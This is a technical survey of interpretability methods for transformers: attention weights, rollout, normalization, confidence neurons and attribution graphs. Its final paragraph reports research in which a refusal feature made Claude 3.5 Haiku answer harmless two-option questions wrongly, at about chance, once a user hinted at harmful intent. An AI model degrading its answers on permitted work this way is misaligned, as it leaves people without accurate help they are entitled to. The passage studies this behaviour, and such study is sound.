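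[SEP], a marker that BERT uses to separate passages, had some of the largest attention weights, but its vectors were so short that it added little. Across heads and texts, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP] and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also added less than rarer words because their vectors were shorter, although the two groups had similar weights.

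Kobayashi and colleagues tested attention against human judgment in translation. They trained a German-to-English model and used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for picking the one with the longest weighted vector. Two standard programs for matching words had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. Using vector length reduced the error without changing the network or its softmax, so the improvement came from the measure.

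The lengths of the vectors have no fixed total because the vectors can cancel each other. A vector's length measures the size of a token's contribution, but not whether that contribution reinforces or opposes the others.

[SEP] is an early example of an attention sink, a token that collects weight because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. When most of the weight falls on a token with a tiny value vector, the head contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret their results on [SEP] this way, following an earlier suggestion by other researchers.

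A sink can be important even though it adds almost nothing to the output itself. Suppose a sink with a value near zero has a weight of 0.9 and two words have weights of 0.05 each. Removing the sink would raise each word's weight to 0.5 and make the output about ten times as large. The sink has this large leave-one-out effect because it reduces the other weights.

In generative models the sink is usually the first token. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, report that researchers tried to save memory on long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens. Performance suffered, but also keeping a few initial tokens restored much of it, even when those tokens meant little. The arithmetic above offers a natural explanation. It also means that a high total received from all queries is ambiguous, because many positions may be using the token or just placing spare weight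 on it.

### Attention rollout

In a transformer with many layers, the vector at each position soon contains information from the whole text, much as in a recurrent network. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words. They average the weight matrix W of each layer over its heads and mix it with the identity matrix I, because each position also carries its own vector forward:

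A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

The method then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Each row of A sums to one, and each row of the product is a weighted average of such rows, so it also sums to one. Each position's attention to the input tokens therefore totals one, regardless of the number of layers.

Multiplication has a second effect. Suppose there are two positions and, in every layer, both put 0.2 on token 1 and 0.8 on token 2. Rollout gives:

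| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total for token 1 | Total for token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| 2 layers | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| 4 layers | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.19, 0.81 | 0.44 | 1.56 |

The two positions start out different and end up almost the same. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, use a classical theorem to describe this. If the rows are close to one another, they are all close to their average, which is the list of column totals divided by the number of positions. Rollout then shows which tokens spread most widely, but very little about what a particular position used.

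Biccari and colleagues take the column totals as scores, so a widely used input can score above one. In transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. The top-ranked measurements partly matched those from an approximation to SHAP, but the full rankings agreed only weakly. They warn that growing similarity between rows is not evidence of learning, and that rollout leaves out the values, the normalization layers and all processing between attention layers.

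Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from a position back to each input token. It computes this maximum separately for each token, so two tokens can both use the same pipe. Suppose a position puts 0.5 on each of two intermediate positions, and each of those puts 0.5 on each of the same two input tokens. If we ignore the identity matrix, rollout scores each input token 0.5, and flow scores each of them 1. Flow scores therefore have no fixed total, unlike rollout scores, which sum to 1.

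They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" marker, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and correlated those changes with each method's scores.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
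| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow were both far better than raw weights in the last layer. Flow did better than rollout in the middle layers, but the two did equally well in the last, so dropping the fixed total made little difference in the layer that matters most. The two methods also differ in how they score a path, since rollout multiplies the weights along it and flow takes the smallest. All three methods did badly when compared with gradients on a larger model trained to classify movie reviews, with correlations in the last layer of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

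A more basic limit of rollout as an explanation of outputs is that it produces the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. A token that supports both "cat" and "dog" doesn't have its score divided between them, but the score doesn't show which classes the token supports.

*AtMan* (2023) compares rollout with a method that alters the attention to parts of the input and records how the output changes. On questions whose answers appear in a text, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the other method. On photographs, rollout had 43.6 and the other method 65.5. The models tested were generative, and rollout was not designed for such models. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout would favor early tokens in generative models unless users corrected for how many positions can attend to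 each token.

### Changing the softmax

Researchers have proposed several ways to relax the requirement that attention weights sum to one, mostly for reasons unrelated to explanation. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, note that a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the values it averages. They replaced the softmax with a rule that subtracts the mean of a query's raw scores, divides by their spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. This allows negative weights. But the centered scores sum to zero, so each query's weights still have a fixed total, equal to the shift times the number of tokens. Across more than 25,000 trained models, the change made training less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The experiments did not test the weights as explanations.

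A more common change adds a constant to the softmax's denominator, which works like a sink without a token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a version in which each head learns the constant. In principle, this could make weights more informative. An ordinary softmax gives two tokens 0.5 each whether both have a raw score of −3 or both score 3. With a constant of 1 in the denominator, they get 0.05 each if they score −3 and 0.49 each if they score 3. Adding a third token with the same score would barely change the low weights, but it would reduce the high ones to 0.33. The weights can therefore show when nothing matches well, but a relevant token's weight still depends on how many other tokens are relevant.

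Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged and multiplies the attention output by a number computed from the input. The weights still sum to one, so anyone interpreting them also has to look at the gate. If the gate were 0.1, a weight of 0.5 would pass on only 0.05 of the value.

Affine-scaled attention, the proposal of Bae and colleagues, changes the weights directly. It multiplies them by a scale α between 0 and 1, which depends on the input, and then adds the same small amount to each:

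new weight = α × w + (ᾱ − α) / N

where ᾱ is a running average of α and N is the length of the sequence. When a query can see all N tokens, the added amounts come to ᾱ − α and the new weights sum to ᾱ, whatever α is. The total can vary only for queries that see part of the sequence. The addition also makes small weights harder to read. If α is 0.9, ᾱ is 0.5 and N is 4, a token with an original weight of 0.02 ends up with about −0.08, although nothing about it counts against anything.

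Bae and colleagues trained models of three sizes. In the largest, with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 60.8 percent with ordinary attention, 61.6 with a learned constant and 62.4 with affine scaling. Gated attention scored 61.6 alone and 63.1 combined with affine scaling. The first token also received less weight, which they take as a sign that the weights reflect relevance better. That is plausible, but they did not compare the weights with the effects of removing tokens. The evidence for all of these changes therefore concerns training and performance.

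An experiment with known answers suggests that attention weights can become better explanations while still summing to one. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built mosaics of nine small pictures, one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird. The model had to name that picture, so a good explanation had to give it the most weight. With a softmax, the model was right 95.0 percent of the time but gave the most weight to the correct picture in only 79.8 percent of cases. In simpler artificial data, a model could always be right while treating one of the three classes as background, because the resulting averages were still easy to tell apart.

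Pandey and colleagues then tried other functions whose weights sum to one. Sparsemax, which sets many weights to exactly zero, attended to the correct picture in 91.4 percent of cases, and a function based on squared scores did so in 91.1 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. But the gain in attention was not consistent. When the model averaged processed features instead of raw pictures, the softmax reached 86.2 percent and sparsemax 85.5, and there was no clear benefit on the artificial data. Since only one picture in each mosaic matters, the experiment can't show what happens when several equally relevant items must share the weight.

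The best argument for relaxing the requirement that attention weights sum to 1 comes from sparse attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained existing language models with a switch for every query-token pair. The switch multiplies the softmax weight by 1 or 0, and the remaining weights are not rescaled, so a query's total can be anything from 0 to 1. Training penalized open switches as long as the model's prediction error stayed close to its original level. GPT-2 ended up with 0.22 percent of its connections open and OLMo-7B with 0.44 percent. In GPT-2, that averages far less than one open connection per query in each head, so most queries take nothing from any token and don't need a sink.

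Judged by an intervention test, these models were easier to explain. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that preserved 90 percent of GPT-2's preference for the right answer. The original model needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Features for both "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys in those five heads, so the same attention weight depended on both features.

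It is unclear how much of this is due to the missing total. The retraining also removed over 99 percent of the connections, and Draye and colleagues did not try a version that removed them and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Tokens also still compete for weight, because the softmax runs before the switches. If three tokens have equal raw scores and the third is switched off, the other two still get 0.33 each. The smaller circuits also describe the retrained models, which may reach the same answers in a different way from the originals.

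## Components that act by rescaling every output

A softmax makes attention weights depend on one another by dividing them all by a shared sum. Layer normalization in transformers also uses a shared division, which links everything the network has computed at a position. A component can change every output through this division alone, in which case a common attribution method gives it a score near zero.

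At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running activity vector, called the residual stream. Every attention layer and feed-forward layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Before each reading, the network normalizes the vector:

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned constants for each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. As Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, everything except the division is linear and can be merged into neighboring layers. The division can't be merged because σ depends on the whole vector, so a component that adds to one entry also changes the scale of all the others.

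After the last layer, the network normalizes once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to produce one logit per vocabulary token. Direct logit attribution splits a logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. It holds the normalization scale σ fixed at its value from the actual run and passes each component's output through the remaining linear steps. The scores then add up to the logit, apart from constant terms.

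To find a component's direct effect, one subtracts its output from the final vector, normalizes the result with a recomputed divisor, and measures how much the logits change. This is a leave-one-out effect limited to the last step, since later layers that read the component's output keep their original outputs.

### A component with a score of zero

Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), the sum of (3, 0) from one component and (0, 4) from another. In this simplified example, the network divides the vector by its length, 5, and every output depends only on the first coordinate, which is now 0.6.

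Direct logit attribution gives the first component 3/5 = 0.6 and the second 0/5 = 0. But without the second component, the vector would be (3, 0), with length 3, and the scaled first coordinate would be 1.0. The second component, (0, 4), therefore cuts that coordinate from 1.0 to 0.6 and shrinks every output by 40 percent.

If three outputs multiply the coordinate by 3, 1 and −1, their logits are 3, 1 and −1 without the second component and 1.8, 0.6 and −0.6 with it. Adding the component lowers the leading output's probability from 0.87 to 0.72 but leaves the ranking unchanged. The component's frozen score is zero for every logit, so explaining differences between logits, which removes the arbitrary part of logit scores, still gives it a score of zero.

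The table compares four ways of scoring the two components' influence on the scaled coordinate. The Shapley calculation counts the coordinate as 0 when neither component is present.

| | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Direct effect | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values with the division live | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times value with the division live | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |

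Direct logit attribution gives (0, 4) a score of zero because it freezes the scale, not because its total is fixed. Shapley values have the same fixed total but give (0, 4) a negative score.

The last row shows why people freeze the scale. When it is allowed to vary, gradient-based scores cancel out, as in relevance propagation. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove this in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* for any differentiable loss, provided that the normalization's output does not depend at all on the vector's length. Real layers nearly meet this condition, differing only by a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

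Freezing also distorts the scores of components that do write to the first coordinate. If (3, 0) were the sum of (1, 0) and (2, 0), direct logit attribution would give (1, 0) a score of 0.2. Removing it would lower the coordinate only from 0.6 to 0.447, an effect of 0.153, because the remaining vector is shorter and the network divides by a smaller number.

### The size of the error in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, using GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They computed the direct logit attribution and the direct effect of every attention head for the logit of the correct next token, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap between the two was 49.07 percent of the average size of the direct effect.

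They then removed normalization from the model one layer at a time, replacing σ with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text, and briefly training the model so that it could recover. An extra training penalty kept the vectors at different positions similar in scale. The finished model had an error of 0 percent. A control model given the same amount of extra training but with its normalization kept had an error of 57.85 percent, so the training itself did not cause the improvement.

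The zero follows from the definitions, because the two formulas are identical when the divisor is constant. The 49 percent is informative, but it is an average over heads and doesn't show whether direct logit attribution ranks them wrongly. It also measures error in raw logits. Rescaling changes any part of the logits that all tokens share, and the softmax ignores such changes, so the error in explaining probabilities could be quite different.

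Removing normalization made the models slightly worse. The table gives their loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The loss is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

| | Original | Extra training, with normalization | Extra training, without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
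| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, where removing normalization raises the loss by 0.014 to 0.067. Training for longer did not close the gap. Heimersheim had earlier removed normalization from GPT-2 Small, which raised the loss by about 0.05, and estimated that this was like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

Rare inputs could raise the loss far more. On The Pile, a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130. Three of the 10,000 samples caused this high average, and all three contained characters or character sequences missing from OpenWebText. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

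Baroni and colleagues also expected attribution patching to improve. This method estimates how the output would change if one internal activation were swapped for its value on a different prompt. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the output's gradient, without making the swap. Researchers had blamed normalization for much of the method's inaccuracy, since the gradient through normalization vanishes in the direction of the vector being normalized.

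The test used 480 prompts in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. Removing normalization did not reduce the error on average. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Other nonlinear steps probably cause most of the error. The effect of a swap in an early layer passes through many attention and feed-forward layers before it reaches the output, whereas direct logit attribution skips those layers, so only the final division can introduce error.

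### Neurons that adjust confidence

Heimersheim found that removing normalization from GPT-2 did little harm, and took this as evidence that freezing the scale probably does not hide important behavior. That inference is weak, because GPT-2 could learn to work without normalization even if the original model used it. Heimersheim also found that fixing every scale at its average without gradual retraining broke the model irreparably, and earlier research on individual neurons had already identified one use of normalization.

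In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means less confidence. In GPT-2 these neurons have unusually large output weights, which suggests they matter, but they have little direct effect on any particular logit.

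Both can be true because of the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Like (0, 4) in the example, their output lengthens the vector but adds almost nothing to the logits. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, all the logits shrink, and the probabilities become more even.

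To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, first with the scale live and then with it frozen. (They call the effect with a frozen scale the direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues use that term for the effect with a live scale.) For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was frozen. Stolfo and colleagues warn that direct logit attribution could easily miss this mechanism.

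The analysis could miss large effects. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes active when a passage repeats, which is when the model is most certain of the next token. The researchers repeated 100-token passages and capped this neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first, which reduced entropy by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

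These neurons are an extreme case of multi-role features because each one affects every token in the vocabulary. They receive less credit because all their effects depend on the quantity that the method freezes.

Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading confidence neurons in three versions of GPT-2 Medium: the original, a control, and one without normalization. In the original, replacing all three neurons' activations with their averages lowered entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The effect was smaller in the control and disappeared in the model without normalization, although the neurons there still had large weights and still wrote in directions that the unembedding ignores. This is strong evidence that the neurons work through the division in the normalization step.

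Removing normalization also made GPT-2 Medium more confident, with entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing these neurons explains only part of the models' worse performance. Disabling the top three in the GPT-2 Small control model lowered its entropy to that of the model without normalization, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

GPT-2 XL fits the pattern less well. Disabling its top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. Removing normalization also did not make it more confident than extra training alone did. Its entropy was 2.381 without normalization, compared with 2.396 for the original model and 2.358 for the control, which received only the extra training.

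### How far the results carry over

The mechanism should exist in any model that divides by the size of its activity vector, but its strength varies. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in every model family they examined. Rescaling accounted for about 80 percent of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may be one reason for the difference. A small Pythia model trained with dropout had more directions that its unembedding nearly ignored than the same model trained without dropout.

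Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found neurons of this kind in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons had smaller weights than others, so a search for large weights, which works in GPT-2, could miss them. The researchers gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked for the same fact. Disabling 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 made the model copy the false statement in 2.5 percent of the cases where it had given a third answer, compared with 0.3 percent for random sets of neurons. The figure for Llama-3-8B was 6.2 percent.

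This effect can't come from rescaling alone, at least in Llama-3-8B, which adds no constant after the division. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor never changes which one is largest, and the models always gave their top-ranked answer. So these neurons must also directly affect particular logits, and a frozen-scale analysis could detect those effects.

Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The entropy neurons were largely the same, so they could not account for the change in confidence.

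In larger and newer models, whole dimensions of the residual stream seem to have a similar effect. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined models including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, and found a few dimensions with very large values for almost every token. In models that depend on these dimensions, their learned constant γ is tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1. The large value increases the divisor, and γ then removes most of that value from the result. Such a dimension can therefore shrink all the others at every layer while contributing little itself.

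Qiu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training models with 2 billion parameters. Capping all values at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Replacing normalization with a function that treats each entry separately raised the loss to 2.216, though that model also needed a much lower learning rate, which may explain part of the gap. Adding an explicit gate after normalization gave a model another way to rescale. In a model that already had gated attention, the added gate cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss.

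These results are consistent with the success with GPT-2, where normalization was present during the original training. Kanavalau and colleagues phased normalization out while training small models from scratch, which raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.8 percent, but their largest model had only 30 million parameters. They also found that the final normalization is the hardest to remove. Without it, a model can reduce its loss by making its logits larger whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. Keeping only the final normalization makes training more stable, but direct logit attribution remains inexact because it treats that layer's division as constant.

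In models that keep their normalization, one can isolate the effect of rescaling by removing a component twice, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) applied this test to four unusually large coordinates in a model with 340 million parameters. Average accuracy on four tasks fell from 28.9 percent to 4.5 percent with the scale recomputed, and to 15.2 percent with it frozen at the point of removal. Immediate rescaling therefore accounted for about 44 percent of the loss. Freezing the scale prevented almost the entire loss on one task but only about an eighth of it on another.

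The frozen version is sometimes more useful. When researchers disable attention heads, backup heads may compensate, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups by measuring which heads' contributions grow. Disabling heads also changes the scale, which alters the contributions of unrelated heads. Freezing the scale improved the separation between known backups and other heads from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, and the backups kept about 81 percent of their measured growth.

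## Attribution graphs of language models

An attribution graph shows how a language model arrived at its output for one prompt. Its nodes are mostly learned features that were active, and each edge has a number that measures one node's direct effect on another. A feature can have any number of outgoing edges, so the graph can show each of its roles separately. A feature with several roles can still lose credit, because researchers rank the nodes and discard most of them. Some roles also have no edge, because the method freezes the attention weights and normalization scales.

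### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first replace the model's feed-forward layers, whose neurons are often polysemantic, with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that learns to predict the output of those layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes large numbers of active features.

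The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

When the largest transcoder replaced its feed-forward layers, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easy cases, so the figure is not the match rate for ordinary text.

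A model that matches the original's output half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and hold the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the actual run. These corrections guarantee that the outputs on that prompt are identical to the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

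The graph has four kinds of nodes: the vectors of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the logits of likely next tokens, and error nodes, which represent the corrections. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)

Here w(s→t) is how much t's input rises when the activation of s rises by 1, counting only routes along the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen weights. An effect that passes through another feature appears as a path of two or more edges.

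With the weights and scales frozen, every step along an edge is linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from constant terms. This is a form of completeness that holds at each node separately. It doesn't limit the total of the edges leaving a source. For example, a feature that adds 2 to each of three targets has three edges of 2.

In one of the paper's examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the right letter in the right position. These letter features promote both a "say DAG" feature and the "DAG" logit. The word features also have direct edges to the logit, so each contributes by more than one route.

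### Ranking nodes by influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight, then scale the weights of the edges entering each node to sum to 1. The result is a matrix A, whose entry for a target and a source is the share of the target's input that comes from the source.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Adding up all paths of every length gives

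B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is its total path strength to the output logits, with each logit weighted by its probability. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes, up to about 80 percent of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its share times the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that make up about 98 percent of that total. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. With them, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500.

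Suppose an output takes 0.75 of its input from feature T1 and 0.25 from feature T2. Feature F supplies half of T1's input and all of T2's, and feature G supplies the other half of T1's. Then

influence of F = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

G has an influence of 0.375. F would have the same influence if it fed only T1, so its second role adds 0.25 to its score. Influence therefore adds up across roles.

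The total is still fixed, because every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, and the influences of these endpoints sum to 1 if the logit weights do. In the example, the endpoints F and G have influences of 0.625 and 0.375. A feature can therefore lose influence to other sources of the same target. If T2 gained another input as strong as F's, F's share of T2 would fall to half and its influence would fall to 0.5, even though none of its own edges had changed.

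Pruning can also hide a role that counted toward a feature's score. The four influences are 0.75 for T1, 0.625 for F, 0.375 for G and 0.25 for T2, which sum to 2. T1 and F make up 69 percent of this total, and adding G would raise their share to 87.5 percent, so under the 80 percent rule the published algorithm keeps only T1 and F. F's rank depends partly on its role through T2, but the pruned graph shows only its role through T1.

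Real graphs have many more nodes, so the cutoff is less crude, but it still removes a good deal. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a "completeness score", which is different from the completeness requirement. The score is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that the remaining features account for, with removed nodes counted as errors. For one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95 to 80 percent cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and the score from 0.87 to 0.70.

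### What the ranking leaves out

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each effect, which prevents opposing roles from canceling. In the earlier example of opposing routes, h is 1, u is 3h, v is 2h, and the output is u − v. The influences are 0.6 for u, 0.4 for v and 1 for h, whereas the leave-one-out effects are 3, −2 and 1. If v were 3h, the output would be 0, and relevance propagation would score all three units at 0. Their influences would be 0.5 for u, 0.5 for v and 1 for h. But removing h would not change the output, so a high influence doesn't mean that a feature has a net effect.

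The same thing can happen across outputs. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Both kinds of edge count toward the features' influence in the same way. A reader can see the signs on the edges of the finished graph but can't recover them from the ranking.

Dividing the absolute values of a node's inputs by their total also discards how strongly its sources drove it. Inputs of 6 and −5 become shares of 0.55 and 0.45, and so do inputs of 0.6 and 0.5. In the first case, the node's net input is 1, and removing the larger source would change it to −5.

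Thresholds widen the gap between influence and the effect of removal, because a transcoder feature switches off when its input is below its threshold. Suppose T1's input is 1 and its threshold is 0.6. Without F, T1's input would be 0.5, so T1 would switch off and T2 would have no input. The output would lose everything it receives from T1 and T2, although F's influence is only 0.625.

Influence also gives full credit for support that competing outputs share. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the planned word "accountant" requires "an" instead of "a". In the language model Qwen-3 14B, a feature for "accountant" helped promote "an", so it affected the choice of both the article and the noun.

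Only a small share of the total influence flowed through such planning features. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because much of the influence flowed through features that detect the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an". Yet disabling the planning features made the model worse at predicting "an", though it had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article. Features that determine which of two answers the model gives can therefore carry only a small share of the total influence.

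They also amplified the planning features while holding all other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker than when the other features could respond. Indirect paths therefore mattered here, which supports adding up all paths instead of counting only direct edges.

### How well influence predicts the effects of removal

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence by disabling each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

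A separate test on 20 prompts compared each feature's influence on later features with the fractional change in their activations when it was disabled. The two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Few feature pairs had high influence but little effect, or low influence but a large effect.

This is reasonably good evidence that influence finds features that matter within the graph. But the researchers held attention weights fixed during the interventions, so the test could not detect roles that work by changing attention. They also acknowledge that, with attention fixed, the direct effects in a graph are almost certain to appear, because the interventions apply the same linear weights. The experiments therefore mainly test whether the indirect effects appear too, and the 0.72 includes some agreement that the design nearly guarantees.

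In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. The effects diverged more in size than in direction, and the researchers suspect that the frozen normalization scales may be the cause.

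For their case studies, they often set a feature's activation to the negative of its original value, or to several times that negative value, because setting it to zero changed too little. They usually did this to groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such experiments can confirm that a role exists, but not that the graph measures its size correctly.

### Roles that depend on attention

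An edge can represent information passing through an attention head, but no edge shows why the head attended where it did. In the acronym example, the graph shows almost no influence from the word "National" on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" mainly affects the attention weights. They did not confirm this, but the graph would omit an effect of this kind, however large.

In other cases the omission leaves the graph nearly useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but these show only that the model said "Sally" because the name was in the text, not that the earlier "Aunt" helped the model find it.

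The same problem arises when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added much of the missing information. They write the query and the key as sums of feature contributions and multiply them out. This gives one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for constants and errors. The terms add up to the raw attention score.

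This assigns credit for joint effects to the query-key pair, whereas AttnLRP splits it equally between the query and the key. It also shows separate reasons for attending to the same token. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". One contribution to the attention score for "Sue" comes from a "Mary" feature in the query and a feature in the key for the token after "Mary". Another comes from features for names of aunts and uncles in both the query and the key. A second reason would barely change an attention weight already close to 1, but it can still raise the raw score, which has no upper limit.

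Kamath and colleagues also record how much each attention head contributes to an edge, so a reader can identify the important heads and look up the feature pairs that guided them. For "Aunt Sally", they found that the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They then reduced the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the computation of attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is direct evidence that the features influenced attention, a role that the original graph omitted.

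They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they held attention fixed in all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option's tokens. Weakening those features on B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

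One pair of features can also have opposite effects in different heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention score in heads that detect agreement and lowers it in heads that detect disagreement, while "banana" and "red" does the reverse. In both cases, the original type of graph shows "banana" features contributing to the answer but doesn't make clear why the answers differ. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

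The decomposition covers only the raw score, before the softmax normalizes across tokens, and users still have to look for important competing tokens by hand. Kamath and colleagues also switched to a different kind of dictionary to trace individual heads, so the edges through feed-forward layers are no longer exactly linear.

A feature's role in attention can determine a model's answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when a statement before the question suggested that the user intended harm. They found that a refusal feature in the query interacted with harm-detection features in the keys to lower attention to the correct answer. Steering against that one feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

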